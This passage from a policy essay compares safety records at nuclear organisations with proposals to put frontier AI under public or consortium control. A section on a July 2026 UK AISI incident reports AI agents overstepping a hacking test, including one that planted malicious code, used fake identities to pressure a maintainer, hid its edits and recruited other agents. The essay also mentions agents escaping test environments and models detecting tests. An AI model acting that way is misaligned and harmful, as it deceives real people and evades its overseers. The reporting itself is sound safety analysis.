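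The programme also controlled who joined it and what they learned. The director interviewed every candidate for an engineering post at headquarters and every officer who applied to operate a reactor. New headquarters engineers committed to five years and spent six months at the programme's own reactor school. Ships' crews trained for more than a year before they qualified. More than 5,000 staff had taken a seminar on the Challenger accident. The seminar taught managers to look for minority opinions among their engineers.

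Matthews, McConnell and DiNunno (2004) compared this programme with the rest of DOE in *Safety Management of Complex, High-Hazard Organizations*, a report for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. They wrote that managers in Naval Reactors were not free to trade safety for productivity. Most senior leaders at DOE headquarters, by contrast, served only about two years, and some DOE site and field office managers had no technical background.

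| | Naval Reactors in 2003 | Los Alamos and the weapons programme |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Public | Public |
| Leadership | One director for eight years | About two years for most senior DOE headquarters leaders in 2004 |
| Technical authority | One headquarters office | Divided among the contractor, NNSA's local office and DOE headquarters |
| Contractors' fee | Fixed, with no bonuses | Mostly dependent on performance since 2006 |
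| Training | Central schools | Each group certified its own plutonium handlers until 2011 |
| Laboratories' work | Naval reactors only | Weapons, basic science and work for other agencies |

Both are publicly funded and both have used profit-making companies, so neither fact can explain the difference between the two. In 2003 a subsidiary of Bechtel ran one of the naval programme's two laboratories and a subsidiary of Lockheed Martin ran the other. Bechtel later belonged to the consortium that lost most of its criticality specialists at Los Alamos. Bechtel worked for the government in both places, but at the naval laboratory its customer was technically expert and it could not earn a bonus for meeting a production target.

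Part of the difference may come from the work itself. Naval crews operate a small number of standard reactor designs, and a procedure that works on one ship usually works on its sister ships. At PF-4, many groups do different work with plutonium in one building, and researchers often change what they do, so the Navy's methods would be harder to apply there.

### The Navy's exceptions and secrets

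The Navy did not apply the same discipline to everything on its submarines. On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a deep dive, killing all 129 people aboard. The probable sequence, according to Matthews and colleagues, was that seawater leaked into the engine room, the reactor shut down, and the system for emptying the ballast tanks was too weak to bring the submarine up.

The Navy's inquiry found that the builders had treated the specifications for the reactor systems as mandatory and those for the rest of the submarine as goals. This is unusually good evidence about why the reactor systems did better, because the same public money paid for both parts of the submarine.

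The Navy responded with a programme called SUBSAFE, which made the rules against flooding compulsory and had auditors outside the line of command check that they were followed. In 1968 the Navy lost a second nuclear submarine, Scorpion, with 99 people aboard. Scorpion had not received all the SUBSAFE upgrades, but the Navy never established why it sank, so the upgrades might not have saved it. From then until 2004 the Navy operated more than 100 nuclear submarines without losing another.

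Discipline has lapsed among reactor crews too. In 2007 the Navy removed the captain of the submarine Hampton after finding that sailors had skipped checks on the chemistry of the reactor's cooling water and falsified the records. In 2014 it expelled at least 34 sailors for cheating on qualification exams at a South Carolina training site for reactor operators. Neither case led to a reactor accident, but the training and record-keeping involved are supposed to prevent one.

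Outsiders can see much less of Naval Reactors than of Los Alamos. The Navy classifies most of the programme's technical requirements. The safety board has no jurisdiction over it, and the NRC does not license its ships. A Naval Reactors official helped verify the description in NASA's report. When NNSA reviewed its own management after the Columbia accident, it left out Naval Reactors, citing its "recognized strong safety program".

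The Navy would struggle to hide a serious reactor accident from the crew's families and foreign ports for decades. Near misses are easier to keep secret, so outsiders can't compare the Navy's with those at PF-4. The Navy also complicates the case for outside regulation. Naval Reactors operates in secret and, like DOE, regulates its own nuclear safety, but it seems to do so far better than DOE.

### Pantex tries to become highly reliable

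The Pantex Plant, near Amarillo, Texas, assembles and dismantles American nuclear weapons. Its managers read the research on high-reliability organisations and set out to turn the plant into one.

Hartley, Erhart and Meyer (2009) describe the effort at the Pantex plant in *Safety Culture*. Hartley was the engineer in charge of it, and the other two headed NNSA's local office and the operating contractor, B&W Pantex. The plant began with a programme on workers' everyday behaviour in 2001, and its senior managers took up high-reliability theory in 2007. They decided to concentrate on preventing the worst accidents, reasoning that this would also reduce ordinary injuries.

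The most promising change at Pantex was in how it investigated mistakes. It thoroughly investigated small events that had done no harm but could reveal weaknesses in the organisation, whereas most organisations save thorough investigations for serious accidents. Pantex carried out eight such investigations in 2008. By August 2009 it had given 98 investigators 80 hours of training each. Every department manager had taken an eight-hour course on high reliability, and every employee had taken a shorter one on human error.

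The safety board invited Hartley to teach its staff for a day, and its vice chairman, Mansfield (2009), praised the vision of the Pantex leadership in a letter to the plant's general manager. A later case study, *A Systemic View of Obtaining High Reliability Organization Status*, goes further and describes how Pantex "became an HRO". The study relies on published documents, which are good evidence of the policies managers adopted but weak evidence of how people behaved on the shop floor.

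Pantex also made its progress hard to measure. It scheduled its first plant-wide assessment of safety culture for 2010, after it had trained nearly all its managers. Without a comparable assessment from before the training, a good result could have meant either that the programme had worked or that the culture had always been good.

The results that emerged were poor. In 2011 the board learned that workers dismantling a warhead had taken unauthorised steps. The contractor investigated and surveyed its nuclear explosives safety division. According to a press report republished by the Baltimore Nonviolence Center (2013), eight in ten employees thought that raising concerns would limit their careers. The survey covered only one division, but that division's job was to raise concerns. The contractor deserves credit for asking an awkward question and recording the answer.

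DOE then included Pantex in a series of reviews at the safety board's urging, as Glenn Podonsky, DOE's safety chief, acknowledged in *Statement of Mr. Glenn Podonsky* (2013). DOE investigators collected data in summer 2012 for its *Assessment of Nuclear Safety Culture at the Pantex Plant* (2012). NNSA's Neile Miller called the results "sobering".

More trouble followed under a new contractor, Consolidated Nuclear Security. In November 2015 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board formally recommended that DOE correct deficiencies in the plant's emergency preparations (*Emergency Preparedness and Response at the Pantex Plant*, 2015). A DOE review that month was more favourable. Tabirian's *Pantex Explosives Safety Program Review Identifies Effective Controls, Hazards* (2015) reports that the explosives safety programme was mostly working, although some practices could endanger staff.

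The most serious criticism came in February 2019, when the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board issued Recommendation 2019-1, *Uncontrolled Hazard Scenarios and 10 CFR 830 Implementation at the Pantex Plant*. It concerned possible accidents for which Pantex lacked adequate controls, such as a technician tripping and falling while working on a weapon.

NNSA and the board disagreed about whether NNSA had accepted the recommendation. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2019) reports that the board complained that NNSA had claimed to accept its advice while rejecting parts of it. James McConnell, who had helped write the board's 2004 report before he moved to NNSA, replied that NNSA had accepted the recommendation and that its plan was "a good-faith effort".

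Pantex had no accidental nuclear explosions before or after 2007, but they are far too rare for this to show whether the programme worked. The plant probably got better at investigating small mistakes. However, four years after its managers adopted the theory, many of the people responsible for explosives safety were afraid to speak up. Twelve years after, the board was still finding gaps in the basic controls. Managers can teach high-reliability theory in a day, but employees' willingness to report problems also depends on what happens to the first person who does.

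### Stanford, Livermore and a damaged reactor

Other public laboratories had to stop work soon after Los Alamos did. GAO reports that the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, a California physics laboratory that Stanford University runs for DOE, stopped operations in October 2004 after an electric arc seriously injured a contract employee, and resumed them in March 2005. By then Livermore's plutonium building had also closed.

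These stoppages count against the idea that Los Alamos was uniquely careless. Like the 2004 stand-down, they also show that public laboratories can afford to close for months. But a closure can mean either that conditions were unusually bad or that managers were unusually willing to stop work, and GAO gives too little detail about these two closures to tell which.

The research reactor at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in Maryland, is a better test of outside regulation. NIST is a federal agency, so its reactor is publicly funded, but the reactor operates under an NRC licence. On 3 February 2021, operators were restarting it after refuelling when a fuel element they had not locked into place overheated and partly melted. A small amount of radioactive material escaped from the building, giving the public a dose far below the legal limit. After its own investigation,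 NIST blamed weak operator training and refuelling procedures that left out necessary steps.

An outside regulator had therefore not prevented the kind of failing investigators found at Los Alamos after the 2011 rods incident. The NRC had more effect after the accident, because NIST could not restart the reactor until the NRC gave permission, which it did in March 2023, about two years later. Unlike NNSA at PF-4, the NRC had no programme of its own that a shutdown would delay.

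### Nuclear plants that lost their protection

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, many US states opened their electricity markets to competition. Utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent companies, which had to sell power at market prices. The other reactors stayed with utilities whose prices state regulators controlled. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

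*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) tested this by comparing the change in safety at the reactors that were sold with the change over the same period at those that were not, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose unplanned shutdowns fell by three a year at the sold reactors and by two at the others. The estimated effect of the sale would be a reduction of one a year, because the other two would probably have happened anyway. The method also removes the effect of any fixed difference between the two groups, such as one having better equipment from the start.

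This study comes closer than most to a fair test of whether protection from competition affects safety. Both groups had the same hazard and the same regulator, which counted their safety events in the same way, but only one group lost its protection.

Hausman found that safety was, if anything, better after the sales. Initiating events (malfunctions that cause unplanned changes in power), fires and the more serious enforcement actions became less frequent relative to reactors that kept their old owners, and workers received less radiation. She warns that her estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. The sales also increased output, so the improvement in safety was not due to the plants running less. An earlier study by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found an increase of more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year, about as much as four or five large reactors produce running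 continuously (author's calculation).

Her explanation is that competition made accidents more expensive for the owner. A nuclear plant costs a lot to build but little to run, so nearly all the money from each extra hour of operation is profit. At an illustrative price of $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses $960,000 in sales each day it is shut (author's calculation). A utility with regulated prices could pass many of its costs on to customers, so it had less to lose from a shutdown. Los Alamos was in a similar position in 2004, when the government paid for nearly all of the stand-down.

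Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis after correcting what they considered errors in the data and methods. The effect of the sales became much smaller, and when they left out 2008 and 2009 it was no longer statistically significant. The claim that competition improved safety is therefore fragile. They also found no significant harm to safety from competition.

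Hausman's data cannot measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, so she has to assume that plants with fewer small failures also have a lower chance of a large one. That assumption proved unreliable for ordinary injuries at Los Alamos. It is more reasonable for fires and emergency shutdowns, which are closer to a reactor catastrophe than falls from ladders are. She also expects the result to hold only while a plant is profitable and a strict regulator can close it. An owner who plans to shut a plant for good has little reason to pay for repairs.

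The privately owned Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio shows how both the owner and the regulator can fail. In early 2002 inspectors discovered that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold the pressure. Matthews and colleagues write that people had until then considered the plant the best performer in its region. NRC inspectors had seen rust clogging the air coolers but had not asked where it came from, and the company appears to have put production first. The reactor then stayed shut for two years, the kind of loss Hausman expects owners to guard against.

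Even so, some evidence suggests that closer regulation improves safety. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that US reactors with longer operating licence reviews went on to have fewer reportable safety events, after allowing for many other differences. Reviews also tended to take longer where state governments took part, so the delays did not simply reflect which plants had more problems to fix. The result is still a correlation, and builders facing longer reviews may also have had more time to learn from other plants.

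Together, the reactor studies are evidence against the claim that shielding organisations from competition makes them safer on average, at least where a strict regulator oversees all of them. They are much weaker evidence about industries without such a regulator, where an unsafe firm could keep operating and undercut a safe one.

### Keeping a promise for generations

Todd La Porte, a founder of the Berkeley group, offered another explanation for why some organisations stay reliable. He worked at Los Alamos in 1997 at the invitation of the division that ran its plutonium building, and according to Bourrier he did research there from 1998 to 2003. He wanted to know whether the laboratory could handle plutonium safely for as long as the country needed, which might be centuries.

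La Porte (1998), in *Institutional Strain and Precarious Values in Meeting Future Nuclear Challenges*, argues that an organisation needs institutional constancy, which he defines as "faithful adherence to a mission and its operational imperatives" while politics and society change. It can replace its equipment or reorganise its staff and still be constant if it keeps its original commitment. He says this takes lasting political support as well as practical arrangements, such as money for training successors and people whose job is to spot early signs of failure.

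La Porte interviewed more than 110 people and watched work in the building. He then judged how far the division met each requirement in its research and in its new task of making pits.

| What constancy requires | In research | In pit production |
|---|---|---|
| A formal goal of keeping the original commitment | Evident | Becoming evident |
| Senior leaders who argue for it | Somewhat evident | Not evident |
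| Norms that support it across generations | Somewhat evident | Not evident |
| Pressure from regulators and watchdogs | Somewhat evident | Somewhat evident |
| Staff to work on it, and rewards for doing so | Somewhat evident | Absent |
| Resources for passing on knowledge | Becoming evident | Absent |
| Analysis of future effects | Somewhat evident | Absent |
| Ability to detect and fix early failures | Not evident | Becoming evident |

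He called these ratings subjective estimates and said they should be treated as hypotheses. He also rated the division well on technical competence and sense of mission. But he noticed that a few specialties had very few staff, and that people in the building expected to be punished for reporting their own mistakes.

La Porte's account fits what happened next, including the 2003 plutonium exposure and the 2013 closure of PF-4 after most of its criticality specialists had left. About fifteen years before that closure, he had found no resources for passing on knowledge in pit production. Most explanations of disasters are written afterwards, when an organisation's faults are easy to find, so a warning recorded beforehand deserves extra weight.

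Constancy also distinguishes cases that public or private ownership does not. Naval Reactors and Los Alamos are both public, but Naval Reactors has long-serving directors, its own schools and documents that record the reason for each technical decision. Davis-Besse was private, but so many of the company's managers and the NRC's inspectors had been replaced over ten years that both organisations had lost much of their memory of earlier problems.

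Two cases fit the idea poorly. Los Alamos had plenty of continuity, since the University of California ran it for more than sixty years and many scientists spent their careers there, but the belief that precautions got in the way of science also lasted. The commercial reactors that were sold changed owners abruptly, with no clear loss of safety. La Porte could reply that NRC rules stayed in force and that the commitment to safety therefore survived the sale. But if researchers decide only afterwards which kinds of continuity count, the theory can explain any result.

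Naval Reactors differs from Los Alamos in other ways too, including its contracts and its simpler job, so nobody can say how much of its record comes from constancy alone. Constancy still explains the differences between these organisations better than ownership does, mainly because ownership explains so little of them.

Bruce Matthews, the plutonium division head who had invited La Porte, took the idea to the safety board and was lead author of its 2004 report. In 1998 he had imagined a future in which the NRC licensed the plutonium buildings and formal mentoring passed the older generation's knowledge to the next. His 2004 report was meant to help DOE carry out a board recommendation on overseeing its most hazardous work. According to *Wrap Up* (Jacobson, 2014), the board closed that recommendation in May 2014, although it had not fully verified DOE's ability to check on safety. PF-4 was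 still only partly open at the time.

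## What does the record imply for putting frontier AI in public or consortium hands?

Private companies build nearly all frontier AI, and they compete for customers, investors and staff. Some critics want the government to take over the work, and one proposal names the national laboratories as a model. These critics expect, among other things, that an organisation will take more care once it has no commercial rivals, and the laboratories' record tests that expectation.

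### What the proposals expect

Bruce Schneier, who imagined a chief executive losing his job for spending on security, co-wrote the plan that most resembles the national laboratories. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue that if investors abandon the two companies, the government should take them over and divide their work. The researchers would work in something like a national laboratory overseen by Congress, and the data centres would run like a public power or water utility.

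They expect scientific cooperation to replace the companies' competing training runs. The government could then decide how much computing power to use for training by weighing its cost against the public benefit. They also want the new laboratories to aim for useful AI instead of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs cannot be trusted to control. He complains that almost nobody outside the companies can see what they are building. Even Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said that AGI might be better built as a government project, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

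Schneier and Sanders want public control to end a race, whereas the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, wanted a public programme to win one. Its 2024 report, quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to racing to AGI. The original Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs and founded Los Alamos to design them.

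Other proposals would give the work to an international consortium. One model is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, where member governments jointly pay for machines that none of them would build alone. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a much stricter version, a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only body in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Another model is Intelsat, a satellite organisation governments set up in 1964. Its members invested in a shared network and voted according to their shares, which gave the United States the most influence. These are all consortia of governments, whereas the consortium that ran Los Alamos from 2006 was a group of contractors working for a single government, so its troubles are weak evidence about how an international consortium would perform.

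The United States may end up with partial public control of frontier AI without deciding to. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (June 2026) argues that "soft nationalization" is already under way. It predicts that the government will first see the companies' test results, then set conditions on training and release, and then build the models into classified military work. Outright seizure would become a serious option only if those steps failed or there were a crisis.

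DOE has its own AI programme, the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. It uses the national laboratories' supercomputers and data to speed up scientific research with AI, but the order did not put DOE in charge of the companies that train frontier models.

### The case against government control

Adam Thierer wrote *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He attacks every form of public ownership, including Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for the government to own half of each large AI company and the Trump administration's talks about buying shares.

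Thierer mainly argues that market competition reveals what works by letting many firms try different things. Some of today's leading AI firms were almost unknown a few years ago. Under nationalisation, officials would choose which firms and technical approaches to support, and he thinks bureaucracies are good at preserving whatever already exists. He expects nationalisation to lead to a regulated monopoly and favours for well-connected companies. He would rather have broad taxes and regulations that apply to everyone.

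Most of this concerns innovation, which matters even to people who think AI is advancing too fast. Safety methods have to be invented too, and a monopoly committed to one approach could miss a better one. The record at Los Alamos gives Thierer some support. The lab went twelve years without one of its methods for recycling plutonium, and its only customer had no other supplier. DOE's regulation of its own nuclear safety also fits his warning about the government being both referee and player.

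The reactor studies also suit Thierer's preferred remedy, because competing nuclear plants stayed about as safe as protected ones. However, those plants operated under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which could close them. AI companies have no such regulator. According to The Cairo Review, President Trump's June 2026 executive order rejected compulsory licences and set up a voluntary 30-day period in which companies can show the government new models before release. Thierer's comparison between public ownership and well-regulated markets therefore depends on regulation that the United States has not yet adopted.

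### Would public control remove the rush?

The safety argument for public control is that commercial rivalry makes companies move too fast to be safe, that public control would remove this rivalry, and that no equally strong pressure would replace it.

The laboratories' safety record cannot show whether commercial rivalry makes AI companies hasty, but the companies themselves provide some evidence. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's safety policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less cautious competitor was getting ahead. Companies rarely put in writing that competition might weaken their precautions.

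The claim that public control would remove the rivalry is only partly true of the national laboratories. Schneier and Sanders want to pay AI researchers like civil servants, but contractors run nearly all of DOE's laboratories for a fee. A government that copied this arrangement would bring back some of the commercial incentives it meant to remove. It could avoid them by running the laboratory directly, as Britain chose to do with its weapons laboratory in 2021. If OpenAI and Anthropic became separate public laboratories, they might still compete for money and prestige, as Los Alamos and Livermore do, though probably much less fiercely than they compete now.

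Public control does not remove rivalry between countries. The Manhattan Project had no commercial competitors, but its scientists feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that several of them later blamed the project's lack of caution on mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress. For example, the project accepted what it believed was a small risk that the first test would set fire to the atmosphere.

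Nationalisation could even intensify that rivalry. The Cairo Review argues that if American laboratories look like part of a military programme, China has more reason to bring its own closer to the state, and both countries may end up less secure. An international consortium would end the rivalry among its members, but a consortium of US allies would still be racing China. The plan by Hausenloy and his co-authors avoids that race only if China joins or agrees to stop.

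The laboratories' experience with government deadlines is mixed evidence on whether an equally strong pressure would replace commercial rivalry. Deadlines seem to have changed managers' priorities more than workers' care. But the government could postpone its deadline for plutonium pits because it already had a large stock of warheads, so a late pit did not leave the country undefended. A deadline that comes from a foreign rival's progress is harder to postpone.

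The armed forces may also come to depend on the models. The Cairo Review predicts that if frontier AI becomes central to cyber operations or targeting, the state will demand guaranteed access to it. Like NNSA with PF-4, the government would then have to decide whether to halt work that nobody else could do for it.

Even if all three claims were true, public control would reduce only haste, and some catastrophes have other causes. In 1979, a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores, and at least 66 people died. In 1986, a poorly prepared night shift at Chernobyl, a state-run power station, mishandled a safety test, and the reactor exploded. Neither the laboratory nor the power station had a commercial rival. At Los Alamos, plutonium packages corroded for years because nobody treated them as urgent. An AI project under no time pressure could neglect its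 precautions in the same way.

### A public body loses track of its own test

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a serious accident with frontier AI. AISI is part of a government department and tests companies' models for dangerous abilities. It sells nothing and has no shareholders.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which AI agents had to break into a simulated computer network, for instance to find a protected piece of data. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, to measure the most the models could do. It ran the test 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents went beyond the task and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos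 5, which did so in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five (author's calculation).

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also left messages inviting other agents to cooperate, and later agents found and used the accounts it had set up. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real harm but admits that several cases came close to causing it.

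The activity began on 25 July, and nobody noticed until the 28th, when a general security alarm detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI then stopped every run within an hour.

In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible without breaking its limits, but agents also overstepped in runs with correct instructions. AISI had no system for watching these tests as they ran. It had decided to allow internet access when models were less capable, and it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as they improved. Los Alamos made a similar mistake before three of its four recent glovebox fires, when the work changed and no specialist reassessed the fire hazards.

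AISI's researchers later reran the incident in a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

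The incident is weak evidence about ownership, because a private company had trained the model and a public body had failed to contain it. Private companies had made much the same mistake. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that OpenAI's agents had found a way out of their test environment, and that tests by Anthropic and Meta had been connected to the internet by accident. He said these cases resembled AISI's in that nobody was monitoring the agents.

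AISI had less excuse than the companies in one respect, because a body with no competitors had time to stop and check. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* asks why it was running such a test without better monitoring four days after OpenAI had disclosed its own incident. But the same article praises AISI for publishing a thorough 35-page report within a week, and compares it favourably with OpenAI's account. Accidents at the American laboratories are also unusually well documented.

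AISI also used its freedom to stop testing. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most of its testing about two months later, after adding live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. The laboratories often stopped work too, but Los Alamos took far longer to restart.

### Seven safety features for a single project

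Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven features to make AGI development safer if the United States puts it into a single government project, but takes no position on whether the country should do so. Her proposals draw on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. Five of the features address failures already seen in the American nuclear weapons programme.

| Feature | What the project would do | Nearest failure in the nuclear record |
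|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Report dangerous abilities to its leaders quickly and protect staff who dissent | Explosives safety staff at Pantex feared for their careers if they raised concerns |
| Pause protocols | Let any technical employee halt training, and require proof of safety before major steps | A supervisor let plutonium casting continue during the 2011 rods incident |
| Board oversight | Obtain a legally binding vote from independent experts | The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can only advise |
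| Audit and risk monitoring | Have separate teams check precautions and estimate the chance of catastrophe | NNSA relied on contractors to assess themselves |
| Geopolitics division | Track foreign progress and plan for crises | The Manhattan Project overestimated Germany |
| Verification project | Develop ways to check that countries obey limits on AI | None |
| Automated research plan | Limit how far AI may speed up its own development | None |

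**Information escalation** would require reports at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. Staff could also dissent formally. Hastings-Woodhouse distinguishes channels that only pass a complaint upwards from those that have to settle it, and she prefers the NRC's process, in which a panel of three reviews the dispute. A representative can argue the case to keep the employee anonymous. DOE also has a dissent channel, but it did not reassure the staff at Pantex. Los Alamos had plenty of warnings about its criticality programme, but nobody was required to act on them.

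Pause protocols would let a junior employee stop a training run immediately, but longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior staff. The employee would call a duty officer, who would not interact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Before resuming the run, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe.

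Los Alamos shows how hard it is to get people to use their right to stop work. In 2011 and 2017, workers who knew something was wrong moved the plutonium again before following the rules. An AI project would need to practise halts and reward the people who call them, even when they turn out to be mistaken.

The proposed board differs most from the laboratories. Hastings-Woodhouse would model its membership on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose five members must by law be respected experts, with no more than three from one party. But her board could block new training runs, which makes it more like the NRC. Members would be harder to find than in nuclear safety. She cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk.

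Her voting rule might also solve the problem of vacancies, which has crippled the nuclear board. When that board lost its quorum, DOE gained more freedom, so the government had little reason to fill the seats. Under her plan, the project could not pass a checkpoint without votes from well over half the board. Empty seats would hold up the project, so a president who wanted it to proceed would have to fill them, though the president could still choose people who always voted yes.

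Auditors need access as well as independence. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal right to see companies' models and relies on their goodwill. The American safety board does have a legal right to information, yet DOE refused its requests eight times in the first half of 2026. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general, an official with the power to demand documents. Better audits would not have been enough at Los Alamos, because NNSA already knew about the faults in the criticality programme, but Hastings-Woodhouse's board could have stopped the work.

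The geopolitics division is meant to avoid repeating the Manhattan Project's mistake. Hastings-Woodhouse would keep its analysts separate from the developers, who might exaggerate foreign progress to justify going faster. The analysts would also plan for events such as the theft of a model or an attempted coup by project insiders, which has no parallel in the laboratories' accident record.

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests housing the **verification project** in one of the laboratories, possibly Sandia, which already works on detecting secret nuclear activity. The task would be harder than nuclear inspection, because inspectors can measure how enriched a country's uranium is, but permitted and forbidden computing look physically the same in a data centre.

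The automated research plan deals with AI systems that help build their successors. Hastings-Woodhouse estimates that if these systems made development thirty times as fast, people might need at least thirty times as many hours to check the work. She therefore wants a firm limit on the speed-up. PF-4's specialists have struggled to review much smaller changes, though plutonium production, unlike AI development, cannot speed itself up.

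### How far the comparison holds

Specialists can calculate much of the danger from plutonium before anyone handles it. The NRC also sets numerical standards for reactors. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, a reactor's designers must show that they expect a large meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can make such calculations for a frontier model, and she concedes that developers cannot yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. Tests of models are also less reliable than tests of plutonium, because a model may detect a test and behave differently.

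The laboratories' record is more discouraging for AI because an AI project would first have to invent a way to evaluate safety. Los Alamos knew how to evaluate its plutonium operations and still left 110 of them without a proper evaluation. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that a project insisting on proof of safety would probably have to pause.

AI also changes much faster. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that progress has outpaced several risk-management practices, and that some risks now appear while a model is still in development. At Los Alamos, eight years passed between NNSA's finding against the criticality programme and the 2013 pause. If a new generation of AI arrived every six months, that delay would span sixteen generations (author's calculation), and an AI project that reacted as slowly would be correcting faults in models it had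 long since replaced.

In another way, AI incidents are easier to learn from. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the July incident in simulation and varied the conditions to see what the model did. Investigators of the 2003 plutonium exposure couldn't repeat the accident, so they had to reconstruct it from one corroded can. If developers studied their near misses as carefully as the July incident was studied, they could gather evidence much faster than the laboratories did.

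The risk of theft is a stronger reason for public control than the accident record. Hastings-Woodhouse cites research by the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, which found that companies may be unable to protect their models from determined foreign governments without state help. A thief could copy a model and spread it around the world, and nobody could get it back. But the government can protect a company without owning it, and Los Alamos's trouble with classified material shows that public ownership does not guarantee good security.

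Public pay might drive away the people a project most needs. Schneier and Sanders would let researchers leave if they were unhappy with civil-service salaries. The Cairo Review describes a similar danger in China, where a nationalised laboratory could lose its best researchers and fall behind even with privileged access to computing. Unlike plutonium specialists, AI specialists can choose from many other employers. If safety researchers left first, an AI project could end up like Los Alamos in 2013, with ambitious plans and too few people to check them.

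Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing top technical talent into government despite offering less pay than private companies, which suggests that lower pay need not prevent a public project from recruiting well. But AISI recruits people to test models, and a national project would have to keep the much larger staff who build them. Pay was also not the main complaint of the criticality specialists who left Los Alamos, so a higher salary might not have kept them.

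The best argument for a single project is that it could stop without losing to a domestic competitor. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that it could set one standard for when to pause, with no risk that the least careful company would gain by ignoring it. Los Alamos kept its only customer through stoppages that would have ruined many firms.

Companies can stop too, at least briefly. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Los Alamos had no competitors, yet it stopped in 2004 only after an accident and in 2013 only under pressure from NNSA.

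But one company's pause does little to slow the whole industry. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in December 2026 that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous AI abilities by only two or three days. If one national project did all the frontier training in the United States, a six-week halt there would stop that training nationwide. Foreign laboratories would carry on, so the length of the halt would depend on how far ahead the project's leaders thought they were, which the Manhattan Project's leaders badly misjudged.
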